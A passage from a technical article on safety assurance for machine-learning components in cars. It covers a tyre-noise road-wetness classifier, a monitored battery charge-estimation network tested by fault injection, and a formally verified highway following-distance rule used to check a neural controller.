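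Porsche already sells a related function in the 911. According to Porsche's *High driving stability even in the rain*, when acoustic sensors in the front wheel housings detect spray, the stability and traction controls intervene earlier and the display shows the driver a recommendation to switch to a wet-road mode. The safety paper does not mention a production car.

### Only a false "dry" is dangerous

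If the classifier reports "not dry" on a dry road, the car is more cautious than necessary, but if it reports "dry" on a wet road, the controls rely on grip that isn't there. Burton and colleagues therefore work from one functional safety requirement, that the component must not report "dry" when the road is not dry.

A classifier that always reported "not dry" would meet this requirement perfectly but be useless, because the benefit comes from correct reports of "dry". Most measures that reduce false reports of "dry" also reduce correct ones.

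The requirement is rated ASIL B. Earlier versions of the component were rated only QM, because limits elsewhere in the vehicle restricted what the controls could do with the classifier's output, so a wrong output could do little harm. The project team wanted more benefit from the component and examined the effects of relaxing those limits. More of the responsibility for safety then fell on the classifier.

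Burton and colleagues do not give the ratings behind the two grades, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose the exposure rating is E4, because wet roads are common. With tight limits, a false "dry" might cause light injuries at worst (S1) in a situation that nearly every driver can control (C1). The sum is 6, which gives QM. With looser limits, the injuries might be severe (S2) and the car harder to control (C2), so the sum is 8 and the same classifier is graded ASIL B. A fixed limit in the control software is also much easier to check than a trained model, so the team was giving up a simple safety measure for better performance.

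### Prototypes, a threshold and a polynomial

The method's full name is adaptive generalised learning vector quantisation. In learning vector quantisation, each class has one or more prototypes, which are points in the same space as the data, and a new sample gets the class of the nearest prototype. The generalised version has a formula for how well the prototypes fit the training data. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, give it for one training sample as

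μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻),

where d⁺ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class. The value lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classification is correct. Training lowers the total over all samples by pulling the correct prototype towards each sample and pushing the wrong one away.

The adaptive version used for tyre noise works as follows:

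1. Software reduces the audio signal to a list of features, numbers that engineers have designed to describe the sound.
2. Training produces prototypes for "dry" and "not dry" that lie as far apart as possible. There is only one for "dry".
3. A threshold sets how far from the dry prototype a sound may lie and still count as dry. The team used test data to find a suitable value.
4. Training also fits a polynomial that shifts the dry prototype to suit the circumstances.
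5. On the road, the software extracts the features, shifts the dry prototype and measures the straight-line distance between the two. A sound within the threshold counts as dry, and any other sound as not dry.

This invented example has two features, low rumble and high hiss, each on a scale from 0 to 10. At 80 km/h the dry prototype has rumble 6 and hiss 2, written (6, 2). The not-dry prototype is at (5, 7), and the threshold is 2.

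A sound at (7, 3) lies √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 from the dry prototype, so the classifier accepts it as dry. A sound at (6, 4.5) lies 2.5 away, beyond the threshold, so the classifier rejects it. This second sound is still closer to the dry prototype than to the not-dry prototype, which is 2.69 away, so a plain nearest-prototype rule with no threshold would have classified it as dry.

Now suppose that hiss grows with speed even on a dry road, and that the polynomial sets the dry prototype's hiss to 2 + 0.03 × (v − 80) at v km/h. At 130 km/h the prototype moves to (6, 3.5). The sound at (6, 4.5) is then only 1.0 away, so the classifier accepts it.

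### What engineers could check

The prototypes have the same form as the features, so specialists could compare them with what they know about the sound of dry and wet roads. The matching rule and the polynomial are simple enough that the team could study the whole region classified as dry and look for patterns of error. In the example, a reviewer could draw this region on paper as a circle that moves up as the car goes faster.

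The method also limits the effect of small disturbances. Moving a sample x to x′ cannot change its distance d from a prototype p by more than the length of the move:

|d(x′, p) − d(x, p)| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖.

The sound at (7, 3) is 0.59 inside the threshold, so no disturbance of its features smaller than 0.59 can change the answer. Checking this takes one subtraction. Burton and colleagues argue that there is no part of the feature space where a small change could grow into a drastic and unexpected one. They could therefore study the influence of a factor such as tread depth without worrying about sudden jumps between the depths they tested. This let them plan test coverage over fewer dimensions and significantly reduced the number of field tests.

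The guarantee covers only the features. The processing that turns raw sound into features could still magnify a disturbance or discard the difference between wet and dry. The team checked for this by confirming that the processing did not give dry and wet signals similar features, and by analysing mathematically what the data compression lost. The classifier also still gives a yes-or-no answer, so if a wet road's sound lies 2.01 from the dry prototype, a small disturbance could cause it to be classified as dry.

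### Too many combinations to test

To find out what could cause a false "dry", the team listed everything that affects the sound. They grouped the influences under tyres, road surface and the medium that carries the sound, then split each group into properties, such as rubber compound, pressure and dimensions for tyres. They allowed only values that occur in practice, such as existing tyre sizes. In principle, the operating domain is every feasible combination of these values, and there were far too many to test, even for this fairly simple function.

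The paper doesn't give the number, but ten properties with five values each would have 9,765,625 combinations. Testing only the lowest and highest value of each property would leave 1,024. Trying a standard set-up and then moving one property at a time to each extreme would take 21 tests.

Burton and colleagues used expert judgement to make such cuts. They considered how much each property mattered for the classification, how the sensing works physically and whether properties might depend on each other. For tyre dimensions, they tested only the smallest and largest sizes. They did not test combinations of tyre size with other properties because they could find no correlation that would affect performance beyond each property's own effect.

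That last step is risky because it relies on the same assumption that caused the additive tyre model to fail, which treated grip and braking as separate effects. If the assumption is wrong here too, the remaining tests are unlikely to reveal it, because they leave out the combinations where the problem would appear.

A doctoral thesis from Porsche's chassis development department, *Indirekte Schätzung des Fahrbahnnässegrads zur Detektion von gefährlichen Fahrzuständen* (Schmiedel, 2023), gives some reason for concern. Schmiedel estimated road wetness from the vibrations that spray causes when it hits the car body. On a test rig with 0.6 mm of water, summer and winter tyres gave similar signals. With 1.0 mm, the winter tyre's signal rose clearly while the summer tyre's did not change, so the tyre's effect depended on water depth.

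Testing only the extremes can also mislead. When Schmiedel mounted the sensors in the wheel arch of a real car, the signal levelled off as speed increased and then fell, so tests at only the lowest and highest speeds would have missed the peak. Schmiedel attributed the fall, which did not appear on the rig, to air turbulence in the wheel arch and to a film of water that cushioned the impact of new drops. The results show that tyre, water and speed can interact in ways that are hard to predict from a laboratory. They are not evidence that Burton and colleagues cut the wrong tests, because Schmiedel used vibration sensors and not microphones.

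### Defaulting to "not dry"

Because their list of influences might be incomplete, the team designed the component to favour the safe answer. When predictions conflict, it reports "not dry". It reports "dry" only after combining samples from several sensors over several time steps, which also helps against brief disturbances such as loose gravel hitting the car. If a sound is ambiguous, the component can mark its output as invalid, which makes the chassis control act conservatively. The engineers could also skew the signals towards the not-dry prototype where necessary.

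Combining sensors reduces errors less than multiplying their error rates would predict, because the sensors can fail for the same reason. If two microphones each gave a false "dry" once in 100 samples, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 samples. But an unusual road surface that sounds dry when wet would probably cause both to give a false "dry" for as long as the car stayed on it.

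### Testing and the safety case

In simulation, the team fed the classifier recorded and synthetic sounds and added noise to check its robustness. They also ran structured tests based on the list of influences, along with difficult cases from earlier drives. They then checked the list itself through field tests on a test track and on public roads, and revised it when the listed properties could not explain a result. Some of the evidence came from the earlier QM version of the component, but it had not been collected with these aims in mind, so new tests were needed to fill the gaps.

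The safety case rests on five main claims:

- The team understands the operating domain well enough for the technical safety requirements to be complete.
- The learning method is capable of the task.
- The training data cover the critical conditions.
- The trained classifier performs well enough.
- The classifier copes with changes in its surroundings and with differences between test vehicles and production vehicles.

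Under the claim about the learning method, the team recorded the method's strengths, its known weaknesses and the countermeasures. This is good practice because an assessor would otherwise have to find the weaknesses alone. The team used the safety case mainly to discuss and evaluate its own work during the project, and Burton and colleagues recommend that a qualified outside party examine it. Their paper does not include error rates or the number of tests, so readers can judge the argument's structure but not its strength.

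### The price of a single prototype

With only one prototype for "dry", the classifier generalised poorly. The polynomial helped, but not enough for completely new types of road surface. One prototype and a threshold can represent only one compact region of dry sounds, and dry concrete may not sound much like dry asphalt.

Low capacity is less dangerous here than it would be in a steering network, because this classifier has a safe answer to fall back on, while no steering angle is safe in every bend. An unfamiliar dry surface will usually fall outside the threshold, which only makes the car overcautious. The dangerous case is a wet surface that happens to sound like the familiar dry one. The safe fallback makes such a simple model defensible, and Burton and colleagues acknowledge how much it helped them.

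The polynomial helped the classifier recognise dry roads at high speed, but in certain situations it moved the dry prototype slightly towards the region for wet roads. This created a new hazard, because the classifier could then report a wet road as dry. In the two-feature example, suppose a damp road at 130 km/h produces a sound at (5.5, 5.2). This point is 3.24 from the original dry prototype, well outside the threshold, but only 1.77 from the shifted one, so the classifier reports "dry".

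Straight-line distance also doesn't account for how features vary together. Suppose rougher asphalt raises rumble and hiss together, while water raises hiss and muffles rumble. At 80 km/h, sounds at (7.2, 3.2) and (4.8, 3.2) are both 1.70 from the dry prototype, so the classifier accepts both, although the second fits a wet road better. Distance was also the classifier's only measure of uncertainty. The team proposed adding better uncertainty estimates and a detector for unfamiliar sounds.

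An obvious remedy is to learn a distance that takes the relations into account. Saralajew and colleagues tested a model that does this, along with several others, on images of handwritten digits, using nine attacks that search for small changes that cause an error. The table gives the percentage of images each model still classified correctly under whichever attack was most effective on that image. In one test the attacker could change the image by a total distance of up to 1.5, and in the other each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

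| Model | No attack | Limited total change | Limited change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype per digit, plain distance | 83 | 49 | 2 |
| 128 prototypes per digit, plain distance | 95 | 68 | 5 |
| One prototype per digit, learned distance | 88 | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99 | 50 | 0 |
| Convolutional network trained on attacked images | 99 | 52 | 93 |

The learned distance raised accuracy by five points but removed most of the robustness. Saralajew and colleagues explain that it can stretch some directions so much that a small change in the image becomes a large change in the space where the model measures distance. On this evidence, the plain distance was a reasonable choice for the tyre classifier, despite its blind spot.

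Using 128 prototypes per digit instead of one improved both accuracy and robustness, although *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization for Classification in Randomized Neural Networks* (2021) warns that too many prototypes make a classifier generalise worse. A single prototype per class is easier to inspect, since 128 per digit would mean reviewing 1,280 by eye. Burton and colleagues also suggest, without having tested it, that their method may be much less susceptible to adversarial attacks than a neural network. The digit results support this only in part, because the one-prototype model did about as well as the ordinary network against one kind of attack and almost as badly against the other. Results for engineered features of tyre noise could be quite different from those for digits.

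### How much evidence is enough

Burton and colleagues leave open how detailed the list of influences must be, when testing may stop and what statistical performance the classifier must reach. ISO 26262 relies on qualitative measures for software, and ISO 21448 leaves developers to set targets for each function. The team therefore made a qualitative argument for robustness and used field tests to confirm its assumptions. The later ISO/PAS 8800 sets no performance threshold either.

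Field data alone would take a long time to show how rarely a tyre-noise classifier wrongly reports "dry". For another part of the thesis, Schmiedel fitted five Porsche 911s with optical wetness sensors and had them driven in commuter traffic from October to April. The cars recorded about 64 hours on damp or wet roads. If the classifier had run throughout those hours without a false "dry", the result would show with 95% confidence that such errors occur at most once in about 21 hours of wet driving. That is weak evidence for a safety function, and it would be weaker still for deep water, because depths above 1 mm were rare.

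A deep network would make the statistical question more pressing. Burton and colleagues expect qualitative arguments about robustness and generalisation to be harder to make for deep networks, and they want future standards to specify different measures for different types of algorithm. The operating-domain study, the safe defaults and the outline of the safety case could be reused for a deep network. However, the safety argument would have to rely more on test results, because the inspection of prototypes and the simple limit on small disturbances would not carry over.

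*Detecting Road Surface Wetness from Audio* (2015) applied deep learning to this kind of task six years before the Porsche paper. In *Data-driven artificial intelligence applications for tyre-road-noise prediction and road condition monitoring*, Demetgul and Lazarova-Molnar (2025) found that researchers had so far applied few deep-learning methods to tyre noise. They do describe a convolutional network that distinguishes 13 types of road in real time, and another network that combines tyre noise with road images to classify surfaces with 96.84% accuracy, or roughly one error in 32. That figure does not separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. Such networks may well recognise dry surfaces that a single prototype would reject. To use one at ASIL B, its developers would still need to show how often it mistakes a wet road for a dry one, on surfaces they may not have tested.

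## A battery-charge estimator assessed under ISO/PAS 8800

The tyre-noise classifier was simple enough for engineers to inspect. When a network is too complex for that, they often add a monitor that can block its output. Researchers at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden proposed adding one to a neural network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) worked out how an independent assessor could examine such an estimator under both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. They also tested how the network responds to faulty inputs.

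### Why charge is hard to estimate

No sensor directly measures a battery's state of charge, the percentage of its capacity that remains. Cars infer it from voltage, current and temperature, and the usual methods all have weaknesses:

- Coulomb counting adds up the current flowing in and out, so small errors accumulate. If the current sensor on a 3 ampere-hour cell is off by 0.03 amperes, the count is wrong by a tenth of the cell's capacity after ten hours.
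- The voltage of a battery at rest indicates its charge, but the battery takes a long time to settle, which *State-of-charge estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2025) gives as a reason why the method is impractical. Lithium iron phosphate cells add another difficulty, which *Residual Bias Compensation Dual Extended Kalman Filter for Physics-Based SOC Estimation* (2025) tries to address: their resting voltage changes little with charge.
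- Physical models have to account for temperature, ageing and the rate of discharge, and simple circuit models only approximate a real cell.

A trained network can capture more of this behaviour. According to *A virtual sensor fusion approach for state of charge estimation* (2025), learned estimates can be more accurate than those from a circuit model, but they don't always change smoothly.

Suppose a battery is 80% full and the estimate is 60%. A charger that relied on the estimate alone would add 40% and push the battery towards 120%. Overcharging can overheat the cells and break down the electrolyte. In extreme cases it causes thermal runaway, in which heat sets off reactions that release more heat. Skoglund and colleagues consider the most severe hazard to be gas escaping into the passenger compartment, which they associate with estimates that are too low. An estimate that is too high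 can leave the driver stranded or let the battery drain too deeply.

### A recurrent network with 30 seconds of memory

The estimator is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from each step to the next. It is built from long short-term memory (LSTM) cells. Each cell holds a stored value and updates it at every step:

new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate value

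The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the cell computes from the current input and the layer's previous output. With an old value of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0.2, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82. A third gate controls how much of the stored value the cell passes on.

Memory helps because a battery's voltage drops under load and recovers gradually, so the same voltage reading can correspond to different levels of charge, depending on how hard the car was accelerating a few seconds earlier.

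Skoglund and colleagues used a network from *Li-Ion Batteries State-of-Charge Estimation Using Deep LSTM* (Wong, Bosello and colleagues, 2021). It has two recurrent layers of 256 cells, with about 790,000 trainable parameters between them, followed by three ordinary layers. It takes 300 readings each of voltage, current and temperature, a tenth of a second apart, and produces one estimate of the battery's charge. In tests at 25°C, its root-mean-square error was 1.57 percentage points.

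The network is large, but each estimate uses only the latest 30 seconds of readings, so it cannot add up the current over a whole journey as coulomb counting does. For a cell with a nearly flat voltage curve, 30 seconds of readings may not contain enough information to determine the charge, and a larger network would not help. A longer history may not help either. In Wong and colleagues' tests at 25°C, the error rose to 2.02 points with 50 seconds of readings and 2.64 with 70.

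Accuracy also depends on the training data. Wong and colleagues trained a similar network on cells for cleaning equipment. Under the standard test, its error was 0.73 points for 3.0 ampere-hour cells but 3.42 points for 4.0 ampere-hour cells. The training data included only one 4.0 ampere-hour cell. A carmaker that switched to a different cell could not assume the old accuracy figures still held.

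### The monitor and the condition it depends on

In the monitor pattern, a complex component performs the task and a simpler one blocks its unsafe outputs. The simpler component must meet the more demanding safety requirements because engineers can specify and check it thoroughly. For example, ISO 26262 allows a team to split an ASIL C requirement so that the monitor is rated ASIL C and the network only QM, provided the two are sufficiently independent. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes this kind of split, called ASIL decomposition. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains a related design in which the monitor switches to a safe but less capable controller.

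The proposed battery monitor contains no AI. It uses voltage and temperature to determine when to block the charge estimate, with the aim of preventing thermal runaway. If the network reports 60% while a cell's voltage climbs past its upper limit, the monitor can detect that charging should stop without measuring the true charge.

The pattern requires a monitor that can intervene in every dangerous failure mode of the complex component. If it cannot, some of the safety requirements still apply to the complex component, and its developers must show that it meets them. Skoglund and colleagues' monitor handles only some of the failure modes, so their network still needs safety evidence of its own.

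The monitor also has to keep working when the network fails. Both use voltage. If they share a sensor that sticks at a low reading, the network may underestimate the charge while the monitor detects no fault. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case for a Simplex design must examine, including shared sensors, power, processors and timing. Engineers must also show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback keeps the system safe. Skoglund and colleagues leave fallback strategies for future work, although a car still needs a way to determine whether to keep charging or driving after it blocks the charge estimate.

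### Dividing the work between two standards

The monitor lets assessors divide the system between two standards. They can assess the monitor, the sensors and the conventional software that prepares the network's input under ISO 26262. The network goes through the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle of requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. Skoglund and colleagues leave out ISO 21448 because the estimator does not use complex sensors such as cameras or radar.

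Skoglund and colleagues treat the charge estimator as a sensor because other parts of the car use its output as a measurement. ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures, and they assign the measures against these failures to the monitor or the network. The table shows what they left to the network, with invented examples.

| Failure | Example | Work under ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Out of range | The voltage input for one cell reads 40 volts | Check that the system detects invalid inputs and responds safely |
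| Offset | The estimate is always 10 points too low | Compare the output with expected values in test patterns |
| Stuck within range | The estimate stays at 60% during charging | Use test patterns and monitor the network in operation |
| Oscillation | The estimate jumps between 40% and 70% | Monitor the network in operation |

The assessor also has to check whether the training data are representative and remain valid. Batteries age, so a network trained on new cells may become less accurate over the life of the car.

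This division is useful, but preventing some of the hardest failures still depends on the network. An estimate stuck at 60% is plausible, so a monitor that checks only voltage and temperature limits may not block it until the battery is nearly full.

### Sticking one bit at a time

ISO 26262 recommends fault injection (deliberately introducing faults) during system integration, according to *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025). Each test needs a fault type, a location and a time.

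Skoglund and colleagues injected faults into recorded battery data before giving the data to the network. Each voltage, current or temperature value was a 64-bit number on a scale from 0 to 1. They fixed one bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the network's predictions with those from the original data, mainly using the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared difference). They tested both settings for bits 3 to 64 of each input, 372 combinations in total, and left out the first two bits because changing them could produce numbers large enough to cause software errors.

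The bit's position matters because of how computers store such numbers. Bit 1 holds the sign, bits 2 to 12 the exponent and bits 13 to 64 the significand, which contains the digits. For example, 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹. The computer adds 1,023 to the exponent of −1 and stores 1,022, which is 01111111110 in binary. If the last bit of the exponent, bit 12, sticks at 1, the stored exponent becomes 1,023 and the number becomes 1.5 × 2⁰ = 1.5. Other stuck bits affect 0.75 as follows:

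| Stuck bit | Part of the number | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 3 at 0 | Exponent | Almost exactly 0 |
| Bit 11 at 0 | Exponent | 0.1875 |
| Bit 12 at 1 | Exponent | 1.5 |
| Bit 13 at 0 | Significand | 0.5 |
| Bit 20 at 1 | Significand | 0.752 |
| Bit 64 at 1 | Significand | 0.75, to 15 decimal places |

Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by a power of two, while flipping a significand bit only adds or subtracts a fraction that halves with each position. In the experiment, the effect on the predictions also fell steeply along the significand. A range check would catch 1.5, since inputs should lie between 0 and 1, but would accept 0.1875.

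Voltage faults changed the predictions most, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Yet sticking bits at 0 altered the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, because the scaled temperature stayed close to 1 and could fall almost to 0. Engineers therefore cannot rank sensor faults by how much they distort the input and must test the network itself.

Some faults also stayed hidden for much of the discharge. Forcing bit 11 of the voltage to 1 had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%, so a short test on a well-charged battery would have missed the fault. Until then the scaled voltage was above 0.5, where that bit is already 1. Below 0.5 the bit is normally 0, and the fault turns a value of 0.4 into 1.6.

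The experiment is good evidence that a single stuck bit can badly distort this network's output, but weak evidence about the overcharging hazard. Skoglund and colleagues tested one public pre-trained model at room temperature and report that its training data contained only six mixed discharge cycles. They argue that the results also illustrate what could happen during charging, because an estimate may be too low when charging begins. However, the network was never trained on a charging battery, so its behaviour during charging, the most dangerous situation, is unknown even without faults. The error measures also give the same score to predictions that are 20 points too low and 20 points too high, although only the low ones lead to overcharging.

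### How much sensor faults cost other networks

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, September 2026) gives comparable numbers. This benchmark applied ten kinds of sensor fault to models that estimate hidden quantities, including battery charge, corrupting one input at a time at 20 levels of severity. The table gives root-mean-square errors for battery charge on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.01 is one percentage point. The ratios come from unrounded errors.

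| Model | Error without faults | Average error with faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Recurrent network | 0.009 | 0.05 | 5.6 |
| Convolutional network | 0.009 | 0.08 | 9.2 |
| Transformer | 0.017 | 0.06 | 3.8 |
| Transformer pre-trained on faults | 0.012 | 0.03 | 2.2 |

The recurrent network was one of the two most accurate models with working sensors, but a fault raised its average error from about 1 point to 5. The decision trees have a low ratio partly because they started with a larger error. At only 10% of maximum severity, at least one fault made them no better than always guessing the average charge. The recurrent network reached that point at 60%, and the transformer pre-trained on faults never did. Across all nine datasets in the benchmark, inputs stuck at a constant value caused the largest errors relative to normal performance.

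Pre-training on faults also helped in a real car. In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) used a network to estimate the angle between where a self-driving Lexus was pointing and where it was going, and the car's controller used this estimate in a closed loop. When they corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time, the car with an ordinary network needed the safety driver within seconds on the first attempt and crossed its virtual track limits on the second. The car stayed stable with a network pre-trained to reconstruct faulty signals, although faults in the forward-speed sensor still made it unstable.

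Another option is to detect the faulty sensor and replace its reading with the average from the training data. In the 2026 benchmark, a transformer trained with randomly missing inputs then lost only about 3% of its accuracy on average across the nine datasets, assuming the detector always works. A recurrent network can serve as the detector. *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) describes a bank of four recurrent-network filters for the sensors in a simulated vehicle suspension.

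Hardware faults can also change a network's weights. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped pairs of bits in the network behind openpilot, a production driver-assistance system, during simulated driving. With random pairs, the car left its lane in 1% of runs, the same as with no fault. When the researchers searched for the most damaging bits and flipped them at dangerous moments, the car left its lane in 76% of runs. A random memory error is very unlikely to hit those bits, but an attacker could target them, so random fault injection can make a network look much safer than it is against deliberate attack. *FaultGene* (2026) injects faults into a whole driving system, using delayed sensor data, misaligned sensors and bit flips in the processors.

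### Testing the monitor itself

Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor must detect stuck inputs, but they did not test whether theirs does. They plan to evaluate it in later work.

Such a test needs a definition of when the monitor should act. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats a monitor as a classifier that should intervene only if continuing would break a stated safety condition. Engineers can then count correct, false and missed interventions. For the battery, they could simulate charging with faulty inputs and no monitor, note which runs exceed a safe voltage or temperature, and then repeat every run with the monitor on. A missed intervention could let the battery overheat, and a false one might stop the car from charging.

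The results would apply only to the network in the test, because retraining can change which errors the monitor catches. Suppose a network makes 1,000 dangerous underestimates and the monitor catches 990, missing 10. Retraining cuts the underestimates to 100, but they are harder to recognise and the monitor catches only 80. It now misses 20, twice as many as before.

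## A highway controller checked by mathematical proof

The battery monitor still lacks a tested rule for when to intervene. For a car following another on a highway, engineers can derive such a rule from the physics of braking and prove that it prevents collisions. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) did this for a neural network that chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. They then checked the network against the rule and found thousands of situations where the network acted unsafely.

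The task came from a shared case study for the 2025 ABZ conference, which supplied a written specification and a driving simulator called highway-env. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

### Control and motion in one program

A controller makes decisions at separate moments, but the car keeps moving in between. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, can describe both the decisions and the motion in one program. Some instructions set a value, test a condition or repeat a block, as in ordinary software. Another kind of instruction lets quantities change for a while according to a differential equation, such as position changing at a rate equal to speed. A program can also leave a value unspecified, and a proof must then cover every value it could take.

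Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a toy car whose position p must stay above zero. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The safety claim is roughly

p > 0 → [(choose any v; check that p + T·v > 0; move for at most T seconds)\*] p > 0.

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that the condition that follows them holds after every possible run. With p = 30 m and T = 1 s, the check accepts a velocity of −20 m/s, which leaves the car at 10 m, and rejects −40 m/s.

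Simulating every run is impossible, but an invariant makes it unnecessary. An invariant is a condition that holds at the end of a cycle whenever it held at the start. Here the invariant is p > 0. If p is positive and the velocity passes the check, p is positive at the end of the cycle, and it stays positive in between because the velocity is constant. The next cycle therefore starts from a positive position, so the same argument applies for any number of cycles.

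Many tools for checking a neural network in a closed loop analyze the system's motion only for a fixed time, often just seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that this is not enough for cruise control, which has to be safe however long the trip is.

The toy program leaves v open, so its proof covers every controller that chooses only velocities that pass the check. A description of all the permitted choices is called a control envelope. *CESAR* (2023), a method for deriving envelopes automatically, uses the example of a train that must stop before the end of the track. The train may always brake but may accelerate only if enough track remains, a rule with the same form as the highway rule.

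### Deriving the safe distance

The highway model has two cars in one lane. The lead car may brake or accelerate at any moment, as hard as its limits permit. The following car reacts at least once every T seconds. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as it can just after the following car has made its decision.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and are 5 m long. The following car can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and reacts within 1 second.

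1. A car at speed v that brakes at b needs v²/(2b) to stop, which is 400/10 = 40 m for both cars.
2. If both cars brake now, the distance between them is the same at the end as at the start. Their positions must be more than 5 m apart, or the cars would overlap.
3. If the following car idles, it can travel 20 m before it next has a chance to brake. It therefore needs more than 5 + 20 = 25 m.
4. If it accelerates for 1 second, it travels 22.5 m and reaches 25 m/s. It then needs another 62.5 m to stop, 85 m in all, while the lead car stops after 40 m. It therefore needs more than 85 − 40 + 5 = 50 m.

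At 30 m, then, the network may brake or idle but not accelerate.

For the general rule, write vₑ and bₑ for the following car's speed and guaranteed braking, vₒ and bₒ for the lead car's speed and hardest braking, L for the length of a car and a for the chosen acceleration. The distance must exceed

L + vₑ²/(2bₑ) − vₒ²/(2bₒ) + (a/bₑ + 1)(vₑT + aT²/2).

The last term accounts for the distance the car travels and the speed it gains before the next decision. In the example, it equals 20 m for idling and 45 m for accelerating. The term drops out if the car brakes with at least its guaranteed force. A separate clause covers gentler braking that stops the car within the reaction time.

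The table applies the rule to other situations. Distances are in metres, and the lead car can always brake at 5 m/s².

| Situation | Brake | Idle | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars at 20 m/s | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Both cars at 30 m/s | 5 | 35 | 70 |
| Following car at 30 m/s, lead car at 20 m/s | 55 | 85 | 120 |
| Both at 20 m/s, following car sure of only 3 m/s² of braking | 31.7 | 51.7 | 91.7 |

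The safe distance between cars depends far more on the difference in their speeds than on speed itself, and a fixed distance doesn't account for this. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a safety component for a highway simulator enforces 20 m between cars, while its own car drives at 20 to 29 m/s. If a lead car at 20 m/s could brake to a stop at 5 m/s², a car behind it at 29 m/s with the same brakes would need more than 49 m to stop in time. A fixed 20 m is therefore safe only if the other cars never brake like that.

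### Why the rule keeps working

The invariant for the highway is that the cars are not touching and would not touch if both braked now until they stopped. Suppose the following car is 30 m behind the lead car and idles just as the lead car starts to brake. One second later, the following car has travelled 20 m and the lead car 17.5 m, so they are 27.5 m apart. The lead car, now at 15 m/s, needs 22.5 m to stop, and the following car still needs 40 m. With 5 m added for the length of a car, they must be more than 40 − 22.5 + 5 = 22.5 m apart to avoid touching, so the invariant still holds. The following car then brakes and stops with 5 m between the bumpers.

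If the following car had accelerated instead, the cars would be 25 m apart after one second, but braking would require 45 m. Even if it then braked fully, it would hit the lead car two seconds later while travelling 10 m/s faster. The decision to accelerate comes three seconds before the crash, when the cars are still 25 m apart from bumper to bumper, so a monitor that intervened only when the gap was short would act too late.

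KeYmaera X proved the general rule, with symbols in place of the numbers. The main proof for a car following another has about 21,000 elementary steps and ran in 15 seconds. It allows reaction time and braking force to vary within their bounds during the trip. Prebet and colleagues also proved a corresponding rule for a car with another behind it, where the safe response is to accelerate away. Their work on the network covers only the case where the network's car follows another.

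### Three ways to use the rule

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, 30 m apart, and the network gives accelerating a score of 0.6, idling 0.3 and braking 0.1. A monitor detects that accelerating breaks the rule and applies its fallback, braking. A shield instead picks the highest-scoring action that the rule allows, so the car idles. Both use only the network's outputs, so its size doesn't matter.

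The shield keeps more of what the network learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives a small example in which a simulated car learned to drive around a block by trial and error. The car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while without one it was still crashing at the end of training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) tested a shield in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The unshielded car collided in ten of them and the shielded car in none. The shielded car also reached its goal slightly more often (96.25% of scenarios versus 95.35%).

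The third use is to verify the network itself before it drives. A verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's highest-scoring action breaks the rule. If no such state exists, the safety proof extends to the network, which can then drive without a monitor. This approach also suits tasks with no obvious fallback.

Most network verifiers handle only linear conditions, but stopping distance depends on the square of speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore built NCubeV, a tool that encloses the curved condition between straight pieces, runs an ordinary verifier on those, and checks each apparent violation against the exact curve. If the network fails, NCubeV can list all the input regions that contain violations.

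A counterexample does not always lead to a crash. In the example, accelerating at 45 m breaks the rule but can cause a crash only if the lead car brakes hard. To find actual crashes, Prebet and colleagues ran simulations from a representative input in each region.

### The first network

Prebet and colleagues could not use the agents supplied with the case study. In the specification, "brake" slows the car down, but in the simulator's configuration for those agents, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The team therefore trained a new network whose three actions set the acceleration directly.

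That network drove flawlessly in the simulator's ordinary traffic. NCubeV then checked it for the two-car case and found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the lead car made an emergency stop.

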